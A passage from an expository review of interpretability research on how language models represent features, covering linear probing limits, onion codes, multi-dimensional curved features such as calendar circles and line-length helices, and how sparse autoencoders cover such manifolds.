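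A feature's direction and its probe can differ. In the invented "mardi" example, projecting the activation onto the "French" atom gave too high a reading. The probe vector (0.78, 0.67, −0.50) is perpendicular to the day-of-the-week direction and gives the correct amount, 3, apart from rounding. Each probe needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's direction and its probe can even be almost perpendicular if the vectors are allowed to be long. An SAE's encoder rows and atoms may therefore differ for good reason, and neither is the "true" direction on its own.

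They then ask how many dimensions are necessary to store m features if at most k are active at once. Classical results in compressed sensing show that a number proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough if the reader may use a nonlinear method, such as searching for the code with the smallest L1 norm. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to

k² log m

is enough, and that roughly quadratic growth in k is unavoidable when m is large enough. Adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe does not help much. This matters because an SAE encoder is a set of such probes.

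The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k, then k active features of strength at most 1 can change a reading by at most ε. By the formula in the proof, about 2,000 dimensions can hold a million features if three are active at once and readings may be off by up to 0.5. With 40 active, the same construction needs more than 350,000 dimensions, far more than language models have.

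These figures assume the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading the same way. When the feature directions are random, most of the interference cancels. With 40 features of strength 1 active in 768 dimensions, the typical interference is about √(40/768), or 0.23. A model that can tolerate occasional misreadings can therefore store many more features than the guarantee allows.

The difference between k and k² means a model could store features as directions that no one-layer encoder can read reliably. The model's next layer couldn't read all of them in one step either. A stronger method might find them, but Bricken and colleagues worried that such a method could recover features the model itself cannot use.

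### When a network should learn a linear code

Garg and colleagues assume that a network stores features linearly and ask how many will fit. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training should produce a linear code. In their setting, hidden variables z generate an input through an unknown, possibly highly nonlinear, invertible function. The network turns the input into m neuron values and predicts a label from weighted sums of them. The true label probabilities also depend on weighted sums of the hidden variables, and n′ is the number of these sums that are independent.

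If m is at least n′, every optimal network represents the relevant combinations linearly. A network predicts perfectly only if its label scores equal the true scores, apart from a constant added to all of them. The true scores are linear in z and the network's readout is linear, so the part of the representation that the readout uses must be linear in z. If m is smaller than n′, the network can't match all the scores, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best achievable representation is generally nonlinear.

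They confirmed this on synthetic data with n′ = 8. A nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one with two, four or six neurons, but both were almost perfect with eight or ten.

The result supports linear codes only under a strong assumption, because the linearity comes from how the labels depend on the hidden variables. A network in superposition, with more features than neurons, can still have enough neurons to satisfy m ≥ n′ if the labels depend on only a few combinations of those features. The proof that small networks should be nonlinear also assumes that the hidden variables fill a solid region of space. Exactly sparse variables lie on a collection of lower-dimensional subspaces instead, so the proof doesn't cover the case SAEs are designed for. For a language model, the relevant n′ would be the number of combinations that affect the next token, and the theorems don't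 determine that number.

Zhou and Klindt also show that if the variables are sparse and the combinations meet the spark condition, they can be recovered from a linear code. In their experiments, supervised sparse recovery was nearly perfect. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time. It did clearly worse when more were active.

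### Onion codes

Csordás and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest example of a network that breaks the strong hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, so that vector had to contain the whole sequence by the end of the input.

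The smallest networks stored each token's position as a magnitude. In a simplified version, the first token has scale 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The state for the sequence "a, c, c" is then

1 × a + 0.1 × c + 0.01 × c = a + 0.11 × c

The largest part of the state is "a", so the network outputs "a" first. It then receives its own output as input and removes "a" from the state, which leaves 0.11 × c. It outputs "c", removes 0.1 × c, and outputs "c" again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

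In this version, the tokens still combine by addition, but the scaling rule fails because multiplying a token's vector by 10 changes its position in the sequence instead of its intensity. An SAE with one atom per token could still rebuild the state exactly. Its latent for "c" would have the value 0.11, with the digits encoding position. The trained networks don't follow this scheme exactly because their scales differ between coordinates.

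Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the final state to replace one or more tokens and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They compared three kinds of edit. The first assumes a separate linear subspace for each position, the second a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the third an onion code. The columns give the size of the state vector:

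| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edit also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence is stronger for the small networks because both linear edits fail almost completely. A linear classifier couldn't decode the whole sequence from the state of a 64-dimensional network, but a classifier that removed one token at a time could.

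This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Onion codes suit information that a network reads out in a fixed order, and the GRUs relied on them alone when space was very short. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn similar codes because they also have to fit many features into limited space, but the researchers did not test this.

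### Error that linear prediction does not explain

If activations contain something other than a sparse sum of directions, it might show up in what SAEs fail to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as SAEs get wider but seems to approach a level above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

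The error is split this way because a missing feature should leave a mostly linear error. If an SAE has no atom for "written in French", its error will contain the French direction in proportion to how strongly the feature is present, and a linear map can estimate this part of the error from the activation. As expected, linear error shrank in wider SAEs, which have room for more features. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. At some other layers it fell somewhat.

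Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, both small differences. The nonlinear part also matters to the model's predictions, since restoring it improved them about as much as its size would suggest.

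An SAE is a nonlinear function, so it can produce nonlinear error even when the activation is a perfect sum of directions, for example by activating the wrong latents. To test this explanation, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a stronger search for the best code. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. The test used the same atoms, so it can't rule out that the dictionary contains blended atoms. Such atoms would give wrong reconstructions however well the encoder chose among them.

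They also tried to predict the nonlinear error from the SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. Each reconstruction explained between 4% and 14% of the error, so some of the missing structure is visible elsewhere in the network, but most of it remains unexplained.

Olah uses "dark matter" for a different possibility, that some features are too rare for any practical SAE to find. An Anthropic SAE with millions of latents included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also contained information about individual coffee shops there. If such features are directions, they should contribute mainly to the linear error, so they would not explain why the nonlinear part stays constant.

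## Evidence that models represent some concepts on curves and surfaces

Onion codes appeared in small networks trained on an artificial task. The evidence from language models concerns a milder departure from the strong linear hypothesis, in which activations may still be sums but some of the parts seem to need two or more dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic search for such parts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Before searching, they had to define what counts as a single multi-dimensional feature, because any two one-dimensional features taken together also fill two dimensions.

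### Features that do not split

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some of the inputs, namely those on which the feature is active. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if someone can rotate and shift the axes so that its coordinates a and b meet either of two conditions:

- The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
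- The feature is a mixture if the inputs fall into two distinct groups and b is constant in one of them, so that this group needs only one dimension. A set of dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed would be an example.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes meets either condition. Points spread around a circle nearly meet this definition. Whichever way the axes are turned, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, so the two are never independent. A straight line also crosses a circle at no more than two points, so no large group of points fits into one dimension.

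Real activations never match these conditions exactly, so the paper replaces them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, meaning how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. If the seven days of the week were equally common and lay at the corners of a regular heptagon, the mixture index would be about 29%, because a narrow band can contain at most two of the seven corners.

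Engels and colleagues use this definition to restate the superposition hypothesis. They write an activation as x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ, where each fᵢ is a low-dimensional vector instead of a single number, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. This model is still linear in Olah's broad sense, and they dispute only the claim that every feature has one dimension.

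### Circles for days and months

The researchers used existing SAEs and trained others for the search. They expected an SAE to cover an irreducible feature with many similar atoms, so they grouped atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and computed both scores for each reconstruction. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining the scores differently moved the months group down to 105th.

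In all three groups, the items lay around a circle in calendar order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is more like a cone. Mistral 7B also represented days and months on circles. Its representation of "very early on Tuesday" was closer to Monday, and that of "very late on Tuesday" was closer to Wednesday. Olah had suggested looking for this kind of continuity.

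Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar problems about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model therefore does not show that the model can calculate with it.

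In the two larger models, the researchers edited the activation of the token that names the starting day or month. They trained a linear probe to map this activation to a point on a circle, using only the five directions in which the activations varied most. They then moved the point to another day or month and set the part of the activation outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so two coordinates are enough to specify the day or month for the later layers. When they tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

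The probe's success is weak evidence that the days form a circle. With seven days and five directions, a linear map could put the days roughly on a circle even if the model arranged them differently. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem because it used the plane from the SAE search, which had grouped the atoms without using day labels. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, edits in this plane put the new answer ahead of the original by 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores) on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. At layer 6, edits in the SAE plane still worked, while edits using the probe trained at layer 8 had no effect.

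### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. A model that stores the months on a circle could instead turn halfway round it, but Llama-3.1-8B does not use this method.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying parts of activations between prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the activations contain the starting month and the number of months to add just before the MLP block in layer 18, and the result just after it. When they copied the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer "14". Copying from two questions with the answer "March" produced different numbers if one had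 a sum of 3 and the other a sum of 15. When the model got the month wrong, the copied activation still produced the right sum in 63% of cases.

The circle of months was present at the token naming the month, but at the last token a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The model adds using circles that represent decimal numbers rather than the calendar. It places a number n on several circles at once, at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees on the circle with period T. On the circle with period 10, 14 shares its position with 4 and 24, and on the circle with period 2 it shares its position with every even number. The main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none of them is 12. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP block. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%,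 whereas removing all the block's other neurons left it at 86%.

These results are compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the month where the model reads it. But they count against the same paper's further claim that the calendar circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". Inferring the algorithm from the shape of the months would have given the wrong answer for this model. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

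### Counting characters in a line

In the most detailed case study, the model's calculations use the curves that researchers see. Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to work out how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit. This is hard because tokens do not come with character counts.

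*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more with its full stop, so the model correctly predicts a line break.

In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond to how many characters into the line the text is. Their ranges overlap, so two are active at once in most positions. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

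The overlapping ranges suggested that the latents covered a continuous curve. To see this curve, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variance among these averages, which form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. The ten atoms lie along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring atoms follow it closely, with slight kinks near the atoms.

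A linear probe also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This is compatible with the count lying on a curve that spans several dimensions, because a linear probe can work whenever the curve rises steadily in some direction, just as height alone is enough to tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

Two experiments show that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when limited to the six dimensions.

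The model then has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at each newline token. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, multiplies the activations of two tokens by learned matrices and takes an inner product to set how strongly one attends to the other. Before the multiplication, a count and an equal width have the most similar vectors, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width and their cosine similarity is near 1. These heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

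A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. For example, one head's output was similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary 91% of the time ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not.

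The first curve also appears only when the outputs of five heads in the model's first layer are added. Each head alone writes along roughly a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to disrupt the model's prediction of a line break in the "aluminum" example. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in code diffs they attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into the example drew these heads' attention away from the newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect on the prediction.

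Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Apart from reconstruction error, either the ten latent values or a position on the curve determines the count. But the curve is often the simpler description. With curves, a boundary head can be described as one rotation instead of a long list of interactions between latents for the count and latents for the width. They call the added complexity of the latent description a "complexity tax".

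They also say that they probably could not have found the curves without the latents. Their first attempts with probes failed, partly because they did not know that the model treats the count and the width as separate quantities. They could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to plot, and that quantity would be harder to identify for a concept less well defined than a count.

### Why a network would bend a number line

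Suppose a network has to store a number from 1 to 150. If it uses one dimension, it must space the values far enough apart to distinguish neighbours despite noise, so the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such large differences in length badly, partly because they rescale activations before most computations, which removes much of the length information. If the network instead uses a separate perpendicular dimension for every value, it needs 150 dimensions. The vector for 41 would also be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 140, so a small error in the number could have a large effect.

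If values are placed on a circle, all their vectors have the same length and neighbouring values have similar vectors. But if 150 values share one turn of the circle, neighbours are only 2.4 degrees apart, which may be too close to distinguish. Adding a second plane in which the values go round five times would put neighbours 12 degrees apart in that plane, while the position in the first plane would still show which of the five turns a value belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the character count lies on a curve in several dimensions for this reason.

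A curve also makes comparison easier. In a simplified version of the boundary head, the count i sits at angle iθ on a circle and the line width k at angle kθ. If the head turns the count by an angle φ, the inner product of the two vectors is

cos((k − i)θ − φ)

The inner product is largest when the remaining space k − i equals φ/θ, so a single rotation works for every line width. In one dimension, it would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak when the line is nearly full.

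Fitting many values into a few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls from positive to negative, then becomes positive again. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compressed an ideal set of 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions. Ringing is thus a form of the interference that superposition causes between features.

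### Curves from the statistics of text

Curves can also arise in models that do no counting or calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are simple models that assign one vector to each word based only on how often words appear near each other. They had already shown that such a model roughly learns the main eigenvectors of a matrix with the entries

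Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. An entry is positive if two words appear together more often than they would by chance.

For the months, each entry in the matrix depends mostly on the time between the two months, so January and March are related about as strongly as June and August. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves around the year. The slowest waves are a sine and a cosine that rise and fall once a year. They have the largest eigenvalues, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive, the twice-a-year wave has about half the amplitude of the yearly one if the association between months fades over roughly six months.

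The same mathematics predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years and a curved sheet for places on a map. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and, to a good approximation, the activations of large language models. The theory covers only word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context.

The circle does not depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues removed all the entries for pairs of months and still recovered the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also tied to particular seasons, so they carry the same information about the time of year.

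Gurnee and colleagues connect their curves to those in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), which defines feature manifolds more formally and proposes that the cosine similarity between activations encodes a concept's own geometry. Its plots of colours, dates and years show ripples much like those in the character count.

These explanations limit what one can infer from a plot. Researchers usually find curves with PCA, and if the similarity between items depends on how far apart they are in some order, the principal components will be waves. Plotting two of them produces a circle or an arch. Such a plot shows that the model represents neighbouring items similarly, which follows from the statistics of text, but it does not show that later layers use the curve as a unit. GPT-2's calendar circles fit this explanation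 well, since the model has them but cannot do calendar arithmetic. A plot of the first two or three components can also leave out dimensions that matter.

### Tests of the shape itself

Interventions can show more than plots, but many test whether the information matters, not whether its curved shape does. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports curved arrangements for days, ages and temperatures, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue varying around the bowl. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The same happened when the model had to name a colour from its numerical code or describe a temperature in words.

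This shows that the positions between the averages have orderly effects on the output. But separate directions for Wednesday and Thursday could give the same result, because weakening one while strengthening the other would also change the probabilities smoothly. If moving from Wednesday to Friday passed through Thursday, that would be better evidence that the model represents the days in order.

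Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the shape in another way. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its activations closer to an ideal shape, without ever telling it whether its answers were right. For month arithmetic, the ideal was the set of decimal circles that Feucht and colleagues had found. For line breaks it was a helix, because the averages for each character count form a helix-like curve in this model too. They also tried simpler targets:

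| Training target | Accuracy on months | Error on line breaks (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| The model's own average positions, spread out | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The plain number | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

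For the months, the circles worked clearly better than a line or the plain number. The closest comparison is with the model's own average positions, which use the same directions and differ only in shape. The ideal circles were 11 points better. For line breaks, the helix was only slightly better than the plain number, so most of the benefit came from a more accurate count, not the curve.

The 73.3% and 71.9% come from the best of many training settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using a separate set of problems, training on the circles and training on correct answers both gave 62.8%.

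Improving the shape alone also did little to improve the answers. When the researchers copied the improved circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the improved helix reduced the line-break error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. For the months, most of the gain from training came from a clearer representation of the sum, which lay outside the directions they had trained. The circles therefore worked as a training signal, but these results do not show that the model's answers depend on how neat the circles are.

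Todd and colleagues' ablations give mixed evidence about the helix's importance. Removing the three directions that their probes used to read the helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, the range they had used to fit the probes, but increased the error on longer lines. Removing the top three principal components of the average activations instead raised the error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

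The model therefore uses a small subspace that contains the curve, but the probes did not identify the part of it that matters most. A feature's probe can differ from its direction, so removing the probe's directions may leave enough information elsewhere. Removing the principal components had a larger effect, but this does not show whether the curved shape matters, because the removal eliminates the count along with the curve.

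### How common curves are

Nearly all the known examples involve concepts that people already think of as ordered or cyclic, such as dates, numbers, colours and places. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used concepts chosen to vary continuously and sentences written so that little else changed. This method can show that many such concepts have curved arrangements, but not what share of all concepts do, although the paper calls manifolds ubiquitous in language models. The paper also describes the word "manifold" as "partly hope", because researchers have not established that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

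Engels and colleagues came closer to a survey because they did not start their search from a list of concepts. They were surprised to find so few interpretable examples. They suggest that they may have failed to recognise others, that most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or that their clustering may have been too weak. Another possibility is that few exist.

No study has measured what fraction of a language model's features are irreducible. The fraction would depend partly on where researchers set the threshold, because both indices measure degrees of reducibility. It would also depend on whether they count curves that appear in the activations but the model never uses.

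## What a sparse autoencoder learns from a curve

An SAE can only add up fixed directions, so if a model represents a concept on a circle, the SAE needs several atoms to cover it. Their arrangement depends on how many atoms are available and how many latents may be active at once. A circle in a plane is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A circle by hand

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and n atoms spaced evenly around the same circle, with one active latent per point. The best latent for a point is the one with the nearest atom. If the angle between the point and that atom is φ, the best latent value is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. Averaging over the circle gives

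mean squared error = 1/2 − n sin(2π/n) / 4π

The error is about 0.18 for four atoms, 0.05 for eight and 0.013 for 16. Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but no finite number removes it.

With two active latents, the four compass atoms rebuild the whole circle exactly, just as they rebuild the seven weekdays.

A second active latent therefore removes an error of 0.18 when the circle has four atoms, but only 0.013 when it has 16. In a real activation, the circle and other concepts share a limited number of active latents. If atoms are plentiful and active latents are scarce, the loss is lower when many narrow latents cover the circle and the second active latent represents another concept. If atoms are scarce, the loss is lower with four atoms on the circle.

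Adding atoms also lowers the L1 penalty, even when the reconstruction is already exact. With four atoms, the latent values for a point on the circle add up to 1.27 on average. With eight, the two nearest atoms can reconstruct the same point with an average total of 1.05, and with 24 the average total is 1.006. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle. The latents divided the circle into arcs, and the loss fell slightly as the arcs became narrower, levelling off only after dozens of latents.

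When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle more finely, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a plane. Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs learned one atom in each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a negative bias to respond to a narrow arc, and with a fixed bias the width of the arc changes with the distance from the centre.

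This matters because real features vary in strength. GPT-2's calendar circles, for example, are more like cones. But Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU latents. A TopK SAE selects latents mainly by angle, so variation in distance from the origin should not stop it from dividing a circle into arcs.

Some curves, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, wind through more than two dimensions. Two neighbouring atoms span a flat surface, and the curve bends away from it. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the gap between the curve and this surface as proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance. With two active latents, the squared error therefore scales with the fourth power of the spacing between atoms, so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a sixteenth. This may be why ten latents were enough to follow 150 character counts closely.

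### Many equally good dictionaries

If all four atoms on the circle rotate by the same angle, the reconstruction is still exact and, when the points are evenly spread, the average L1 penalty stays the same. A continuous range of dictionaries therefore minimizes the loss, however much data is used, and the random starting weights determine which one a training run finds.

The classical uniqueness theorems do not cover this case. The east and west atoms are linearly dependent, and every active pair spans the same plane, so the data do not determine the line along which any one atom lies. When only one latent is active at a time, n evenly spaced atoms can rotate just as freely.

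This freedom depends on the circle being continuous. If the data contained only seven points, one per weekday, an SAE with seven atoms and one active latent would have a single best solution, with an atom on each day. A model that also places "very late on Tuesday" partway to Wednesday fills in the gaps between the points, which gives that solution less of an advantage over others.

### Sums of curves and surfaces

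A real activation would contain a point on a circle plus much else. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* models it as a sum

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

where each term is a point on a different manifold and only a few of the model's manifolds are present at once. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues had already written activations as sums of low-dimensional vectors, and the new model adds that each vector stays on a smooth shape. The researchers use it as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

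The number of coordinates needed to specify a position on a manifold can differ from the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle, for example, needs one coordinate but lies in a two-dimensional plane. The dimension of the flat space sets how many atoms an SAE needs to span the manifold. If each atom covers only one region, the number of atoms needed depends partly on the number of coordinates, since a surface takes more patches than a curve.

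In the paper, an SAE *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms can reconstruct every point on it with an error of at most some small ε. The group can have no more atoms than the flat space has dimensions. Each reconstruction uses the SAE's own latent values for those atoms and ignores all other atoms.

A theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions and k of the SAE's atoms span that space. Suppose also that the dictionary's mutual coherence μ, its largest overlap between two atoms, satisfies

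μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, those k atoms alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The proof compares an exact code for a point, which uses only the k atoms, with the code in use, which may include other atoms. Both give nearly the same point, so their difference maps to a vector of length at most λ. When atoms overlap little, this is possible only if the coefficients of the other atoms are small, so dropping those atoms changes little. The constant grows without limit as μ approaches the threshold.

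The theorem applies less directly to trained SAEs than it seems to. It assumes that the dictionary already contains the right atoms, so it does not show that training would find them. It also covers only one manifold at a time. If one activation contained five three-dimensional manifolds, the same argument would need k = 15, which requires μ to be below 0.035. The codes in the proof also come from orthogonal matching pursuit, not from the SAE's encoder.

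Matching pursuit allows negative amounts, but most SAEs do not. With non-negative amounts, two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, so covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three. Any three directions in a plane include a pair with an absolute inner product of at least 0.5, which fails the theorem's requirement of less than 1/3 for k = 2. An ordinary SAE could cover the circle with two atoms only by using its offset to keep both latents permanently active. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, make the related point that a ReLU confines a group of atoms to a cone instead of the full subspace.

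The four compass atoms reconstruct the circle perfectly. Even so, they do not capture it by the strict definition, because there are four atoms and the circle's plane has only two dimensions.

### Shattering and dilution

When an SAE has more atoms than it needs for a manifold, different atoms can cover different regions. The paper calls this tiling and distinguishes two forms. In one form, shattering, the active sets for different regions are almost disjoint, so moving along the curve switches one latent off and the next one on. The one-latent solution for the circle is an example. It needs more atoms for a longer curve, even if the number of dimensions stays the same.

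In dilution, several latents are active at every point, in overlapping groups that change gradually along the curve. There are many more latents than dimensions, often ten times as many. Eight atoms on the circle, with three active at each point, would allow dilution. Almost every point then has infinitely many exact codes, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

The three arrangements differ in which latents are active together. Under capture, the whole group is active at every point. Under shattering, no two members are active together, and under dilution, some pairs are and others are not. The researchers regard dilution as the real problem for interpretability, because the latents' roles are not clearly separated.

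### The synthetic test

To see which arrangement training produces, the researchers made data from 48 known manifolds. These were circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, with six versions of each. They scaled every shape to the same average size, placed it at a random orientation in 128 dimensions, and summed points from four shapes at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active latents on two million of these sums.

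Their main score tests capture directly. For each manifold, they picked the atoms that best explained its true contribution, discarded the rest, and measured how much of that contribution the SAE could still reconstruct. A score near 1 using only as many atoms as the manifold has dimensions would indicate capture.

The score was highest with about four active latents and lower with fewer or more. The researchers describe three regimes. With very few active latents, each latent served several unrelated manifolds, which they class as shattering. With somewhat more active latents, compact groups of atoms spanned each manifold's space. With many, redundant latents were active at every point and became less specific, which they call dilution.

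The best number of active latents is less clear than this suggests. The 48 shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so a sum of four shapes needs about 10.5. Four active latents allow only one per shape, which is too few to rebuild a circle exactly. When latents were instead grouped by which ones were active together, the groups matched the true manifolds best with about 8 to 16 active latents. That range includes 10.5, so it fits the geometry better than four does.

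The low end also does not match the definition of shattering, in which each latent has its own patch of one manifold. Latents shared between unrelated manifolds look more like the blends that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in SAEs with too few active latents. The test is also mild because the 48 shapes together need only 126 dimensions, counting a line segment as one, so they would just fit into the 128 available without overlapping. They interfere only because their orientations are random.

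Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with a mixture of straight and curved features. For each true feature, they found the learned unit whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature that unit reconstructed. Their own three methods, whose units are groups of atoms, scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the maximum of 0.99. Two earlier methods with multidimensional units scored about 0.71 and 0.38, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The SAE's low score is partly a result of the scoring method, because each SAE unit is a single atom, and one direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly sampled circle. The test confirms that no single latent captures a curved feature, but it does not measure how well the SAE's latents would reconstruct one together.

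### The test on Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* then looks for the same regimes in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most of the SAEs had 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The researchers analyzed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

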